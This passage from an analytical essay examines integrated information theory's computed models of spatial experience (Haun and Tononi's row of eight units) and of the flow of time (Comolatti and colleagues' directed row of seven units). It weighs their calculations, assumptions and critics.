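For comparison, Haun and Tononi kept the same number of units and links but reassigned the links more or less at random, letting some become negative, so that an ON unit made its target less likely to be ON. The scrambled network has 153 distinctions, 20 more than the row. Only one connects both up and down, and none fuses in both directions, so none counts as extended. In 18 the cause and effect don't overlap, and in most of the others they share only a single unit. The paper shows only this scrambled network but reports that others gave similar results.

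Having many distinctions is evidently not enough to produce a spatial structure. But the test changes both where the links lead and whether some of them inhibit, so it cannot by itself isolate the effect of the layout.

Haun and Tononi also consider what would happen if a structure lacked some of its levels. They argue from small diagrams and give no counts. If only the single units had causes and effects, nothing would join them into anything larger, and the system would not be integrated. If only the whole row had a cause and an effect, the experience might be a single undifferentiated "lump". If the whole row and the single units had causes and effects but nothing in between did, the units would have no order, as in the three-unit example of Albantakis and colleagues.

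The notes to the same paper describe two milder cases. If only the topmost distinction were missing, a person would still experience extended patches but would not feel that they belonged to one larger space. Haun and Tononi compare this to agnosia, in which someone sees things but fails to recognise them. If only the bottom level were missing, the person would experience space in less detail. These are conjectures about experience that the model can't confirm, but they show how specific the theory's claims could become if someone found a way to remove one level and leave the others intact.

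### A bright patch and a shift of attention

A blank canvas is a special case, so Haun and Tononi also switched units C, D, E and F ON, as a bright patch in the middle of the visual field might. The same 133 mechanisms still have causes and effects. The relations of CDEF to the smaller distinctions inside it and to its two boundary spots, BC and FG, become stronger on the whole, while its relations to the larger distinctions that contain it become weaker. They suggest that, in experience, the patch stands out more and its location within the rest of space stands out less.

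The formula for the units explains the strengthening inside the patch. Depending on its neighbours, an ON unit has a 0.80 to 0.97 chance of staying ON, whereas an OFF unit has a 0 to 0.11 chance of switching ON, so neighbours make more difference to a unit that is ON. Repeating the calculation for C and D with both ON gives a joint effect on each other of about 0.117, up from 0.081.

At the edge of the patch, B is OFF and C is ON, so each makes the other less likely to stay in its present state. The pair BC still scores about 0.090 for its effect, slightly more than on the blank canvas, because the formula again takes the absolute value. The prominence of the edge in this model therefore depends on a technical choice in the measure, and a version that counted only increases in probability would treat the edge differently. Haun and Tononi warn that the results for a bright patch can depend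 strongly on how the units respond. For instance, if links between active units grew stronger with use, most of the distinctions and relations that those units specify might also become stronger.

The structure remains "generally extended", in Haun and Tononi's words, but the number of distinctions that extend in at least one direction falls from 117 to 75, a large drop for a patch of light. The sky around a star does not seem to lose a third of its spatial character when the star appears, and Haun and Tononi stress how stable experienced space is. The patch takes up half of the row here, and a small patch in a large grid would presumably disturb a much smaller share of the structure. This defence is reasonable, but it again relies on a network larger than the one they computed.

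Attention has a gentler effect. To simulate it, Haun and Tononi lowered the threshold of C, D, E and F by 10%, from 0.25 to 0.225, while all units stayed OFF. This slightly raises these units' chance of switching ON, for example from 0.111 to 0.122 for an OFF unit with two active neighbours. Many relations become stronger, especially those involving CDEF, CDE and DEF, and 112 of the 133 distinctions still extend in at least one direction.

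The simulation matches the experience of attention only in part. Haun and Tononi describe attention as highlighting one region "at the expense of the rest of the canvas", but they don't report a loss elsewhere to match the gain in the attended region. The simulation is more interesting as another case, like the inactivated unit, in which the Φ-structure changes although the activity stays the same.

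### From a row to a sheet

The visual field has at least two dimensions, and the cortical areas Haun and Tononi have in mind are sheets. They therefore examined a flat hexagonal grid in which each unit links to itself and to six neighbours. To allow for the extra links, they reduced the weight of each neighbour link to 0.0625, made the response curve shallower with an exponent of 3, and raised the threshold to 0.4125. All units were OFF.

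They worked with a corner of the sheet instead of unfolding all of it. Even a small hexagonal patch of 19 units has 524,287 candidate mechanisms, compared with 255 for the row. They illustrated three distinctions whose causes and effects cover roughly the same units as their mechanisms, and showed a sample of distinctions that connect, fuse and include. They also state that every unbroken patch of the sheet specifies a distinction. This is plausible because the same result in the row follows from links between neighbours, but they did not confirm it with a complete calculation.

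The small row is still the main computed support for the account of space, though later summaries can make the evidence sound stronger. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026) still uses the mechanism CDE in a row as its example of a spot, and it cites the 2019 paper for the statement that the two-dimensional space of the visual field can be unfolded from hexagonal grids. It also acknowledges that unfolding remains computationally prohibitive.

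If rows and sheets both yield extended structures, some feature of the structure must make one a line and the other a surface. To identify it, Haun and Tononi adapt a definition of dimension from the mathematician Henri Lebesgue. One can cover a line with short strips of paper that overlap at their ends. However short the strips, one can lay them so that no point is under more than two. When small overlapping patches cover a floor, some points must lie under at least three, but a pattern like brickwork keeps the maximum at three. The dimension is this maximum minus one, which gives 1 for the line and 2 for the floor.

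In a Φ-structure, smaller distinctions replace the strips of paper. CDEF, for instance, contains the pairs CD, DE and EF. The distinctions CDE and DEF cover it, because together they contain all of those pairs and no others, and no unit lies in more than two of the covering distinctions. Similarly, BCD and DEFG cover BCDEFG, and one can divide them further into BC, CD, DE and EFG, again with no unit in more than two. In an ideal row, where only unbroken runs of units counted, such a division would always be possible, and the dimension would be 1. An ideal hexagonal sheet would have a dimension of 2.

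The actual row is not ideal, because some of its distinctions have holes. Some of its smallest extended parts cover B and D without C, or C and E without D, and they cross over the ordinary pairs. Haun and Tononi conclude that the row strictly has dimension 2 and compare its shape to a long, flat ribbon. They expect the actual sheet would have dimension 3, like a plane with some thickness, but did not calculate its dimension.

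The structure that is meant to correspond to a line comes out as a ribbon, which is more than a minor flaw in a theory that promises a one-to-one match. Nor does the sheet's extra thickness explain why the world looks deep. The thickness arises because the units on either side of a given unit act on it jointly, which also happens in the row, and it is unrelated to how far away things appear.

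## The computed model of time: a row of seven units with unequal links

Comolatti and colleagues model the felt present with another short row of simulated units. This time the links are stronger in one direction than in the other, and that inequality has to account for why time feels like it flows rather than just extends. The same weights and counts appear in Comolatti's doctoral thesis, *When lightning strikes the brain* (2024), which contains a near-final version of the paper. The thesis draws the row the other way round, so its worked examples are mirror images of the ones below, where the now is on the right.

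### Seven units and a delay line

The units run from a, at the then end, to G, at the now end. Each unit links to itself with a weight of 0.3, to its neighbour on the then side with a weight of 0.6 and to its neighbour on the now side with a weight of 0.1. Comolatti and colleagues use capital letters for units that are ON and lower-case letters for units that are OFF. They unfold the state abcDefG, in which only D and G are ON.

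This pattern comes from a second row of seven units, the delay line, which brings in signals from the ear. A sound switches on the unit at its now end, and the activity moves one unit towards the then end at each step, so the line holds a record of the last seven steps. Each unit of the delay line drives the matching unit of the grid. If a step lasts 30 milliseconds, abcDefG means that one tone is sounding now and another sounded about 90 milliseconds ago.

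The delay line cannot produce the feeling of time by itself. Influence runs through it in only one direction, so its φs is zero, and Comolatti and colleagues place it outside the complex. They add that a delay line can represent time only for someone who already knows what time feels like.

The grid's own units do not pass activity along. Instead they "endorse" whatever state the delay line puts them in. If a unit's state differs from its input, the unit flips. If the two agree, the links within the grid help to hold the unit where it is, and its chance of being ON at the next step is

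p(ON) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × Σ w × I × I\*))

Here s is the unit's present state, counted as +1 for ON and −1 for OFF. For each incoming link, w is the weight, I is the sender's present state, and I\* is the state assigned to the sender in the calculation to test its effect. If the senders keep their actual states, I × I\* is always 1, and each link adds its full weight towards keeping the unit in its present state. For a unit in the middle of the row, the weights add up to 1, which gives it a 0.73 chance of staying ON if it is ON, or OFF if it is OFF. The chance is 0.71 for a and 0.60 for G, which have only one neighbour each.

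These chances are modest. Without the delay line, the whole row would repeat its pattern only about 9% of the time. The newest version of the theory requires a system to have more than one possible next state, and this row fits that requirement better than the silent row for space does.

Under the formula, an OFF unit also helps to keep its neighbour ON if that is the present pattern. Fixed links could not do this for every pattern, so Comolatti and colleagues assume that the links adjust through short-term plasticity, or brief changes in the strength of synapses. This adjustment has to take less time than the pattern lasts, which is about 30 milliseconds, and that is a demanding requirement.

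Because the links adjust to support any pattern equally, silence and a melody yield the same distinctions with the same φ values, and only the ON and OFF labels change. This fits the observation that time flows in silence too. In the model of space, by contrast, the row lost a third of its extended distinctions when it contained a bright patch. But the row for time cannot by itself explain why a note stands out against silence. Comolatti and colleagues expect active units, together with higher brain areas, to warp the structure locally, though they do not compute this.

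### Why causes lean towards the now

Seven units form 127 candidate mechanisms, and 79 of them specify distinctions. This equals the number of sets with no gap longer than one unit, and the same rule gives 133 for the row of eight. The unequal links evidently leave the list of mechanisms the same as for an ordinary grid, but they change where the causes and effects fall.

In the pair bc, unit b receives a link of 0.6 from c and 0.3 from itself. If both units hold their states, b will keep its state with a probability of 0.711. The least damaging cut removes b's link to itself and lowers the probability to 0.642, so the pair's effect on b has a value of 0.711 × log₂(0.711 / 0.642), or about 0.103. Adding c to the purview lowers the value to about 0.085, because c depends mostly on D, which is outside the pair. The probability that b and c will both keep their states is only 0.420, and the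 least damaging cut lowers it to 0.365. The effect of bc is therefore on b alone.

The backward calculation gives c alone as the cause. In the row for space, the cause and effect of the pair CD covered the same two units, but here the cause is on the now side and the effect is on the then side, with no overlap.

This happens only if the links are unequal enough. With weights of 0.5 and 0.2 instead of 0.6 and 0.1, the effect of bc would score about 0.113 over both units and 0.106 over b alone, so it would cover the whole pair. For the shortest moments, then, direction appears once the inequality passes a certain point, rather than growing gradually with it.

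In longer unbroken runs the cause and effect do overlap, but the cause omits the unit nearest the then, and the effect omits the unit nearest the now. As with the pair, this is because the strong links run from now to then, so the units that most influence a run lie towards the now, and the units it most influences lie towards the then. Comolatti and colleagues think this is why what we experience in the now seems to flow towards the then.

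The words "cause" and "effect" can mislead here. A cause concerns the state of some units one step earlier, and an effect concerns their state one step later, but the felt order depends only on the units' positions. The cause therefore ends up on the side that feels latest.

### Four distinctions that make a small flow

Comolatti and colleagues base their account on the distinctions whose mechanisms are unbroken runs of units, a choice that needs separate justification. They say these make up nearly a third of all the distinctions, but a row of seven units has 28 unbroken runs, which would be slightly more than a third of a total of 79. Four of these distinctions are enough to show all the properties of flow.

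| Mechanism | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| cDe | De | cD |
| bcDe | cDe | bcD |
| cDef | Def | cDe |
| bcDef | cDef | bcDe |

Each of the four is directed. For example, the cause of cDef contains f but not c, while its effect contains c but not f.

The run bcDef includes two of the others. It includes cDef by forward inclusion, on the side of the now, because both the cause and the effect of cDef fit inside the *cause* of bcDef. It includes bcDe by backward inclusion, because both the cause and the effect of bcDe fit inside the *effect* of bcDef.

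The distinctions cDef and bcDe show directed connection. The effect of cDef covers exactly the same units as the cause of bcDe (c, D and e), but the effect of bcDe and the cause of cDef share only D. This asymmetry orders the two, with bcDe as the predecessor and cDef as the successor. They connect in a third distinction, cDe, whose cause and effect lie within both the effect of cDef and the cause of bcDe.

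For fusion, cDef and bcDe together cover the units from b to f, and the distinction bcDef covers exactly those units and includes both cDef and bcDe. The same pattern repeats along the row, with the usual exceptions at the ends and for the shortest and longest moments.

Writing after the paper's journal publication, Grasso and colleagues still use the run CDE with DE as its cause and CD as its effect. They compare a small group of distinctions with all four properties to a molecule, and suggest that such a group would "start to feel flowing". The calculation doesn't show how many distinctions a feeling needs, so this is a conjecture in addition to the identity between experience and structure.

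The shortest moments fit less neatly than the longer ones. By the same arithmetic, the single unit D has its cause on e and its effect on c, rather than on D itself. The run cDe does not include D under the paper's definition, because neither the run's cause, De, nor its effect, cD, contains both c and e. The run does include pairs such as cD and De, which are better candidates for instants. If these pairs are the instants, a row of seven units would contain six instants instead of seven. This small difference affects duration, which is a count of instants.

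### One state, a whole present

Comolatti and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that the grid's state covers about 30 milliseconds of clock time. Seven units then hold a record of about 210 milliseconds. A present of three seconds would need a row of 100 units, and the 12 seconds that James thought possible would need 400.

The length of the felt present therefore depends on how many units the row has, not on how long the row is active. The whole present exists in a single state. *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* (2025) points out that the Φ-structure depends on hypothetical transitions in the table of probabilities, whether or not any of them takes place. If this is right, a brain that existed for only 30 milliseconds, in the appropriate state, could have a complete experience of notes slipping away.

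This is what Comolatti and colleagues mean by saying that time is a structure and not a process. They rely on James's distinction between a feeling of succession and a succession of feelings. Hearing three notes one after another, as unconnected experiences, would not amount to hearing them *as* a sequence. Something has to connect the notes, and in IIT the relations within one Φ-structure do that.

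The delay line is not part of that structure. If someone reversed the delay line but left the grid alone, new sounds would enter at a and move towards G, and the theory implies that the listener would feel the latest note as the one furthest in the past. Comolatti and colleagues expect felt order to match clock order in a brain well adapted to its surroundings, but the match comes from how the brain developed and is not part of what flow is.

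They count this looseness as an advantage. In some experiments, a later stimulus changes how people experience an earlier one. Signals from higher areas could produce this effect by changing the state of units near the "then" end of the row. The same areas might contain grids that extend past the "now", where expecting a familiar note would switch on a unit before the note arrived. The computed row has no units for what comes next, so it models only the stretch from "now" to "then".

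### Snapshots, retentions and extended experiences

Philosophers have developed three main accounts of how we experience a stretch of time, and Comolatti and colleagues take something from each.

On the snapshot or "cinematic" view, experience is a series of momentary experiences, like the frames of a film. In a commentary titled *Physical time within human time*, Wittmann (2023) attributes such a view to Gruber and colleagues (2022), who regard the smooth flow of time as an illusion in their paper of the same title. In IIT, too, brief experiences follow one another, and Grasso and colleagues call a single experience a "snapshot". But each of these snapshots contains a succession with a direction, whereas an ordinary film frame shows one instant.

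The retentional view, which comes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, is closer. It also places a stretch of time within a momentary act of consciousness. That act has three aspects: an impression of what is happening now, a "retention" of what has just passed and a "protention", or anticipation, of what is about to come. Comolatti and colleagues accept much of this description, but object that it neither sets out the relations between moments nor identifies anything physical that could account for them.

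Husserl's now is more than the end of a sequence, however. Bogotá and Djebbara (2023), in *Time-consciousness in computational phenomenology*, quote him as describing each now "above all as the new", which pushes aside the now before it. In the row, the unit at the now end, G, differs from the others only in its position and its missing neighbour. If anything, its distinction is weaker, because nothing beyond it acts on it strongly. The published weights give G by itself a φd of about 0.11, half the 0.23 of a unit in the middle. The vividness of the now would have to come from the denser connections to other areas that Comolatti and colleagues conjecture. Bogotá and Djebbara also warn that we can be led by diagrams of time to treat a continuous process as a thing laid out in space, and the same worry applies to a row of units.

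Extensional theorists hold that an experience takes up as much time as it seems to. Another commentary, *Physical time within human time*, takes this view and describes the present as a single experience with successive parts, spread over a second or probably less of ordinary physical time. This makes it easy to see how one present could run into the next, because the two could share a part. Comolatti and colleagues reply that it is unclear what it would mean for parts at different times to overlap physically. They think calling the relation between the parts "diachronic" only labels it for an observer who already knows what flow is like.

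*Experience and Time* raises a different difficulty for the extensional view. If our most basic experiences are spread over time, what I am experiencing at this instant depends partly on what happens next, which the paper treats as implausible. IIT avoids this difficulty because the row's present state determines the whole felt present.

The three camps also disagree about the timescale of experience. Kent and Wittmann (2021), in *Time consciousness*, distinguish short "functional moments", which are not conscious, from the experienced moments that the brain builds out of them over several seconds. In IIT, a state of about 30 milliseconds is enough to support an experience. A longer row of units would lengthen the felt present but would not resolve this disagreement, because Kent and Wittmann think that the integration itself takes time.

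### How far the model answers the 2022 objection

Singhal and colleagues object that IIT neglected continuity, flow and extent. They start from a 2015 footnote in which Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote that successive experiences should occupy non-overlapping windows of time, and that the seemingly continuous stream of consciousness would really be a series of snapshots.

Singhal and colleagues argue that this undermines the identity between experience and structure. If experience feels continuous while the structures come in separate pieces, the feeling and the structure don't match. Calling the continuity an illusion does not help, because the illusion would also be an experience, and IIT would have to explain it.

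The model explains continuity within a single present, because moments overlap and fuse in the Φ-structure itself. Continuity from one present to the next is harder to explain. Comolatti and colleagues say that in principle a new Φ-structure arises at every tick of clock time, which might be as short as a picosecond. Since neurons change far more slowly, consecutive structures would be identical or nearly so. This replaces the separate windows of 2015 with windows that overlap almost completely. The change is hard to reconcile with Tononi and Koch's reason for keeping the windows separate, which was to avoid counting the same causes more than once.

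Even an unbroken series of nearly identical experiences would be a succession of feelings, which James distinguished from a feeling of succession, and that distinction counts against IIT. A single tone stays in the delay line for seven steps, so it belongs to a long series of presents, first at G, then at f, and so on. Yet we hear it once, as one tone moving away. Each Φ-structure contains the tone at some distance from the now, but none contains the fact that it was closer a moment earlier. A defender could reply that there is no further experience of this change, and that the sense of having just heard the tone arrive is also part of the current structure. This reply is consistent, but it implies that nobody ever experiences one present turning into another.

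Singhal and colleagues also doubt that a complex could support contents that unfold at different speeds, because IIT allows it only one grain. When we listen to speech, for example, we follow syllables, words and intonation at once, and these take very different lengths of time.

The model partly answers this doubt, because moments of many lengths coexist in one state at one grain. Comolatti and colleagues also suggest that further grids in higher areas would bind speech sounds into syllables and words. But Singhal and colleagues give a harder example, from the philosopher Rick Grush. A melody repeats the same five notes in three bars, and the notes sound different the third time because of the earlier bars. At 30 milliseconds a unit, a row of 33 to 67 units could cover the one or two seconds required, but it couldn't explain the difference in sound, because its distinctions and their φ values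 are the same for every pattern of notes. The explanation would have to come from the higher areas, which the model leaves out.

Singhal and colleagues also proposed a new axiom, that experience always has an extent, is continuous and has an asymmetric direction. Comolatti and colleagues agree that flow needs a physical explanation but reject the axiom because of the reports of timeless experiences. Singhal and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that people also describe some of these states as contentless and unspecific, so taking the reports at face value would threaten the existing axioms too. According to Barrett and colleagues, IIT allows an experience with a single component but not one with no components. It is not settled which kind meditators are describing.

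Singhal and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the model in print. Barrett and colleagues, who are outside Tononi's group, call the accounts of space and time a notable achievement and say no other major theory of consciousness has developed anything comparable.

Other critics want something the model was not meant to provide. Sanfey (2024), in *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time*, considers IIT's focus on spatial structures instead of events in time a deep flaw, so a row of units in one state would not satisfy him. *Consciousness emerges from temporal integration across biological scales* (2026) overstates the problem when it describes IIT as largely agnostic about when, and within what limits of time, integration must occur. The theory has a rule for the interval, and the model ties the length of the present to the number of units, but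 nobody can apply the rule to a brain.

### Passage, or only order?

The model needs to produce more than order, because a row of houses also has an order but does not pass. Balashov (2023), in another commentary on the article by Gruber and colleagues, lists the perception of flow and the asymmetry between past and future as separate parts of our everyday picture of time. Gruber and colleagues also discuss a dynamic "whoosh" in experience that needs its own explanation.

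The model gives an order and an asymmetry, and both are intrinsic. In the row of units, causes lean one way and effects the other, so no one has to choose which end comes first, as they would with a street. Comolatti's thesis makes the stronger claim that directedness, together with directed inclusion, connection and fusion, is necessary and sufficient for the experience of time.

Nothing in the structure moves, but this is a weaker objection than it looks, because a static thing can carry information about change. Singhal and colleagues point out that nothing in the brain has to be red for someone to see red, so why should anything flow for someone to feel flow? They answer that time is special, because experiences and the physical processes behind them both take place in time. But they also mention that a speedometer's needle can indicate motion at an instant.

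IIT allows no observer to interpret the lopsided overlaps, so the overlaps themselves have to be the feeling of passage. Even if they have a direction, one can still ask why it feels like time passing and not like, say, a slope. Comolatti and colleagues offer nothing further here, since on their view the match between the two structures is the explanation. The match is less impressive for time than it is for space. Inclusion, connection and fusion correspond to things one can pick out in a melody, but directedness corresponds only to the image of an arrow.

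A commentary by another author, also called *Physical time within human time*, proposes that differences between successive stages of a process, held together within one present, create a "state of tension" that we feel as flow. If so, flow should weaken as experience becomes more uniform, and a perfectly unchanging silence should hardly flow at all. The row of units predicts that flow would persist, because its structure is just as directed when every unit is OFF. Comolatti and colleagues think that introspection supports their account, and cite the silence of *4′33″*, but that example doesn't rule out the rival view, because small changes continue throughout the concert hall and in the listeners' bodies.

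The identity between flow and directed relations also implies that a directed grid anywhere in the complex, even in a visual area, should contribute a feeling of flow. Comolatti and colleagues accept this for V5, an area important for seeing patterned motion, and suggest that directed and undirected grids may intertwine there. But if anatomists found a stretch of the ordinary visual map where the links were consistently much stronger from left to right than from right to left, and the corresponding part of the visual field looked as still as the rest, then either directedness would not be sufficient for flow or that stretch would have to lie outside the complex.

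## What the two matches assume

Haun and Tononi, on space, and Comolatti and colleagues, on time, argue in the same way. They describe a feeling as a set of parts with certain relations, compute a Φ-structure whose parts have the same relations, and conclude that the feeling is that structure. This assumes that the match is hard to get by accident, and that the parts of the structure with no obvious counterpart in experience don't undermine it. It also assumes that the row belongs to a complex, that cortex behaves like a longer row, that the result survives changes in the theory's formulas, and that other kinds of network don't match the feeling equally well. Even if all of this holds, a shared structure may not explain why space and time feel as they do.

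### What adjacency gives for free

If we ignore causes and effects, a row of four units, A, B, C and D, has ten unbroken runs, just as the sky made of four strips had ten spots. Five pairs of runs overlap without either run containing the other.

| Pair of runs | Overlap | Union |
|---|---|---|
| AB and BC | B | ABC |
| BC and CD | C | BCD |
| AB and BCD | B | ABCD |
| ABC and CD | C | ABCD |
| ABC and BCD | BC | ABCD |

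In a row of any length, a run is everything from one position to another, so the overlap and the union of two overlapping runs are also runs. The overlap goes from the later start to the earlier end, and the union goes from the earlier start to the later end. Inclusion, connection and fusion therefore follow from adjacency alone. The months of the year have all three properties. January to March and February to April overlap in February and March and together make up January to April, but nobody thinks a calendar feels extended.

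A sheet is slightly different, because two unbroken patches can overlap in two separate pieces, as when a bar is laid across the ends of a horseshoe. But Haun and Tononi require only that each spot overlap at least one other spot so that their overlap is also a spot, and neighbouring patches meet that requirement.

The account of time also requires that, in the row of seven units, causes are shifted towards the now and effects towards the then. The calculation only has to produce this shift, which the unequal links ensure. Directed inclusion, connection and fusion then follow by the same kind of counting.

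Tononi and Boly reply to a related complaint, that the account of space is only an exercise in geometry, topology and set theory. They argue that the experience of space grounds these abstract notions, which mathematicians developed mostly in the last two centuries. Haun and Tononi suggest that even the ideas of intersection and union may come from spatial experience. This may be right, but it makes the match easier to get. If our idea of overlap comes from the way space feels, anyone who uses it to describe both a visual field and a row of units is likely to find it in both.

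Haun and Tononi's better reply is that not every set of units counts as a part. In the classical theory of parts and wholes, any things together make up a further thing, so four units have 15 parts, including the pair AD. These parts also have the properties of inclusion, connection and fusion. For example, AB and BD overlap in B and together make up ABD. But AD is as much a part as AB, so A is no nearer to B than to D, and the three properties alone don't arrange the units in a row.

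A row differs from a heap in the sets it lacks, and in IIT a set is missing if it is reducible. A and D do nothing together that they don't do separately, so AD is not a distinction. This depends on the system's own causes and effects, not on anyone seeing that A and D are far apart. The months of the year, by contrast, form runs only because people count them that way.

The IIT calculation contributes by selecting certain sets of units, but those sets closely follow the wiring. Haun and Tononi linked neighbouring units in their model, and the calculation produced relations between neighbours. They say themselves that the arrangement of the links makes the structure extended. Barrett and colleagues describe the match as one between the overlaps of unbroken sets of units and the overlaps of spots, which have the same topology. A grid was almost certain to produce that match. The result shows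 that the theory's formulas give sensible results for a grid, which is worth knowing, but it is weak evidence that experienced space is such a structure.

### Distinctions with gaps

The calculation also selects sets with gaps, which people wouldn't normally call spots. In both computed models, a set counts if it has no gap longer than one unit. A row of four units therefore has 14 distinctions: the ten unbroken runs plus AC, BD, ABD and ACD. The only set excluded is AD, whose gap is two units long.

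It is unclear what AC could be in experience. Its effect falls on B alone, so it acts like a second point at B. Haun and Tononi's results contain the same oddity, with 16 distinctions that each cover a single unit in a row of only eight units. Perhaps two distinctions make up one point of the visual field, or each point is there twice. Haun and Tononi don't discuss this.

The problem gets much worse in longer rows. The next table applies the same rule to rows of several lengths. The published calculations confirm the number of distinctions only for seven and eight units, and the other figures are extrapolations.

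| Units in the row | Distinctions | Unbroken runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 10 |
| 7 | 79 | 28 |
| 8 | 133 | 36 |
| 20 | 46,345 | 210 |
| 100 | about 2.4 × 10²¹ | 5,050 |

A felt present of three seconds would need a row of 100 units. In such a row, almost every distinction would have to duplicate the causes and effects of other distinctions or cover a set of units with gaps in it.

Comolatti and colleagues leave out these distinctions, 51 of the 79, without giving a reason. This is hard to reconcile with the identity between experience and structure. If every feature of the Φ-structure is a feature of the experience, then the 51 must contribute something to how time feels, and a match with the other 28 covers only part of the structure.

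Haun and Tononi are in a better position, because they count all 133 distinctions and have at least a partial answer. In their model, attending to the patch CDEF strengthens the sets CE and DF as well as the runs. The sets with gaps could therefore belong to the same introspectible group as the runs around them, and make a spot more prominent without being spots themselves. This is plausible for the duplicates but less so for distinctions with holes, which have no counterpart in the description of the night sky.

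### Whether the row is a complex

A Φ-structure is an experience only if its units form a complex, and neither paper checks whether its row does. Haun and Tononi left out this calculation because they were interested in the quality of experience, not its quantity, but in IIT 4.0 φs also determines whether the row is a conscious entity.

The published weights allow a rough check. If all eight units are OFF and the row is cut in the middle so that D no longer acts on E, the probability that E will stay OFF falls from 1 to 0.998. The loss is log₂(1 / 0.998), or about 0.003, and the φs of the whole row can't be higher than that. For a single unit, with its neighbours as background, replacing its link to itself with noise lowers the probability that it will stay OFF from 1 to 0.6. Its φs is above 0.6, about 200 times the value for the row.

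Under IIT 4.0, only the set with the highest φs among overlapping sets counts as a complex, so this row would break up into eight complexes of one unit each, and there would be no experience of a line. The row would break up because each unit has a strong link to itself, which is part of the same set of weights that gave Haun and Tononi such a clear structure.

This doesn't refute the account of space in the brain, because a grid there would be part of a much larger system. Tononi and Boly explain that a large system forms a single whole only if its units are densely linked, as in a lattice. Otherwise "fault lines" develop, and smaller sets of units have higher φs than the whole. They think the connections in the back of the cortex are dense enough.

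But putting a grid inside a larger complex could also change the grid's structure. The cause and effect of CDE might then include units in other areas, and the best purview might no longer be C, D and E. The grid's distinctions would also have to agree with the state that the whole complex specifies. The assumption therefore requires the rest of the complex to be connected to the grid strongly enough to hold it together, yet to leave the grid's distinctions and relations much as they were. Neither paper unfolds a grid inside a larger system to check whether both conditions can be met.

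### From eight units to a cortex

Haun and Tononi call unfolding real cortical areas "currently unrealistic". To do it, researchers would have to know both the correct grain and the detailed connections.

Barrett and colleagues think the obstacle is more than practical. IIT needs a table giving the probability of each next state from the present state alone. In the usual descriptions of a brain, what happens next also depends on earlier states, so the present state does not fix a single set of probabilities, and the formulas have no definite output. One possible repair is to treat all histories as equally likely, but the results do not always converge as the histories get longer.

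Defenders of IIT can answer, in principle, that the dependence on earlier states comes from describing the system too coarsely. Tononi and Boly assume that the physical world is made of smallest units that change in discrete steps, and that the table of probabilities for these units contains everything there is to know about causes and effects. Physicists do not know whether such units exist, and the assumption does not provide a way to work out the table for a patch of cortex.

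Barrett and colleagues suggest that the theory may have to be reformulated to use only the instantaneous state of the system. That would remove the basis for its account of space. In the instantaneous state of a silent grid, every unit is OFF, and the account derives everything spatial about the grid from what its units *could* do.

They also insist that an approximation differs from a proxy. An approximation requires two well-defined quantities and a limit on how far apart they can be. The row of eight units does not approximate the visual cortex, because nobody can say how large the error is. The case for extrapolating from the row to the cortex is that links between neighbours shape the structure at every size. But Haun and Tononi say that short-term changes in synapses and the activity of inhibitory neurons, among other things, may "markedly change" the structure that a given anatomical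 grid specifies, and might even change how far the complex extends.

The account of time extrapolates even further than the account of space. Much of the visual cortex is known to be laid out as a map with links between neighbours, but Comolatti and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about where the brain has directed grids, or whether it has any.

### How the formulas changed

Integrated information theory was still changing as Haun and Tononi wrote. Earlier versions measured the difference between two probability distributions by the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to turn one into the other. Haun and Tononi replaced this with the measure that Barbosa and colleagues later published. They also introduced a method for computing relations, which earlier versions had left implicit.

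The relations put the units in order, so the account of space depends on a tool that was added to the theory at the same time as the account itself. This looks suspicious, but the addition can fairly be defended because IIT already held that every experience is structured, and so needed some way to compute how the parts of a structure are related.

IIT 4.0 then changed the formula for relations and tightened the conditions for distinctions. Comolatti and colleagues restate the spatial result in the new terms. They show four distinctions from an undirected row and state that the others follow the same pattern, but they report no counts. Tononi and Boly rely on the 2019 paper. Neither work contains a full recalculation of the row of eight.

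The list of distinctions would probably stay the same if IIT's formulas were revised. The rule about gaps fits both the row of eight units, which Haun and Tononi unfolded with the older formulas, and the row of seven, which Comolatti and colleagues unfolded with IIT 4.0. The two rows also have different weights and rules for their units, so the agreement suggests that the pattern of links matters more than the details of the formulas. The number of relations and their strengths would change, but the argument about space doesn't depend on them.

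The results for a bright patch are less secure. In the 2019 paper, the pair BC, at the edge of the patch, counts as a distinction only because the older formula treats a fall in probability like a rise. Comolatti and colleagues, following IIT 4.0, require that cutting a mechanism from its purview *lose* information. BC might then not be a distinction, and the boundary of the patch would look quite different.

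The 2026 revision by Mayner and colleagues is harder still on the blank canvas, because it gives the silent row a φs of zero.

### Which other networks might do as well

Haun and Tononi compare their grid only with scrambled networks. In *Of maps and grids*, Grasso and colleagues add a map without links between neighbours. This map guides a response to a stimulus just as a grid does, but it does not yield an extended structure. Comolatti and colleagues compare their directed row only with an undirected one.

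These comparisons show that a grid can yield the right kind of structure and that a few other networks do not, but they leave open whether *only* grids can. Haun and Tononi acknowledge that a general account of which networks yield spatial structures is beyond the scope of their paper, though they propose that cortical grids are responsible for the experience of space.

An obvious network to try is one in which every unit has a strong link to itself and equally weak links to all the others. Any two units would then act on the same targets, so every set of units would probably be a distinction. With four units, this would give the heap of 15 parts described above, which has inclusion, connection and fusion but no order. If the calculation confirmed this, the properties meant to define extendedness would belong to a network that few people would expect to feel like a line or a surface.

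Haun and Tononi could appeal to their definition of dimension to exclude the heap, or they could accept that such a network experiences a strange kind of space. Four points that are all equally far apart can be the corners of a pyramid, but they can't lie on a line or a flat sheet. Five such points would need a fourth dimension, and a hundred would need 99. A hundred units, all linked to each other, would then feel a space of 99 dimensions, which is hard to believe without a lot of confidence in the theory.

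The model of time lacks the corresponding test. Comolatti and colleagues could have kept the unequal weights but scrambled which units they connect. This would show whether the units' order in the row matters as well as the inequality of the weights.

### Does a shared structure explain the feeling?

Haun and Tononi hold that experience and the Φ-structure are identical, not merely alike in form. Tononi and Boly call this identity "explanatory" because the objective description is supposed to account for everything in the experience.

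Haun and Tononi support this partly by ruling out alternatives, concluding that only the Φ-structure has a separate item for every relation that we feel. One alternative is the wiring of the cortex, since two stars that look close together affect neurons only a few synaptic steps apart. Another is higher areas, where a single neuron can respond to two neighbouring places. But no neuron one level up registers that A is two steps from C and six from G, and there are not enough neurons to register every such distance. A computer could store the coordinates of the two stars and work out the distance on request, but they object that in experience all the distances are there at once, without any request.

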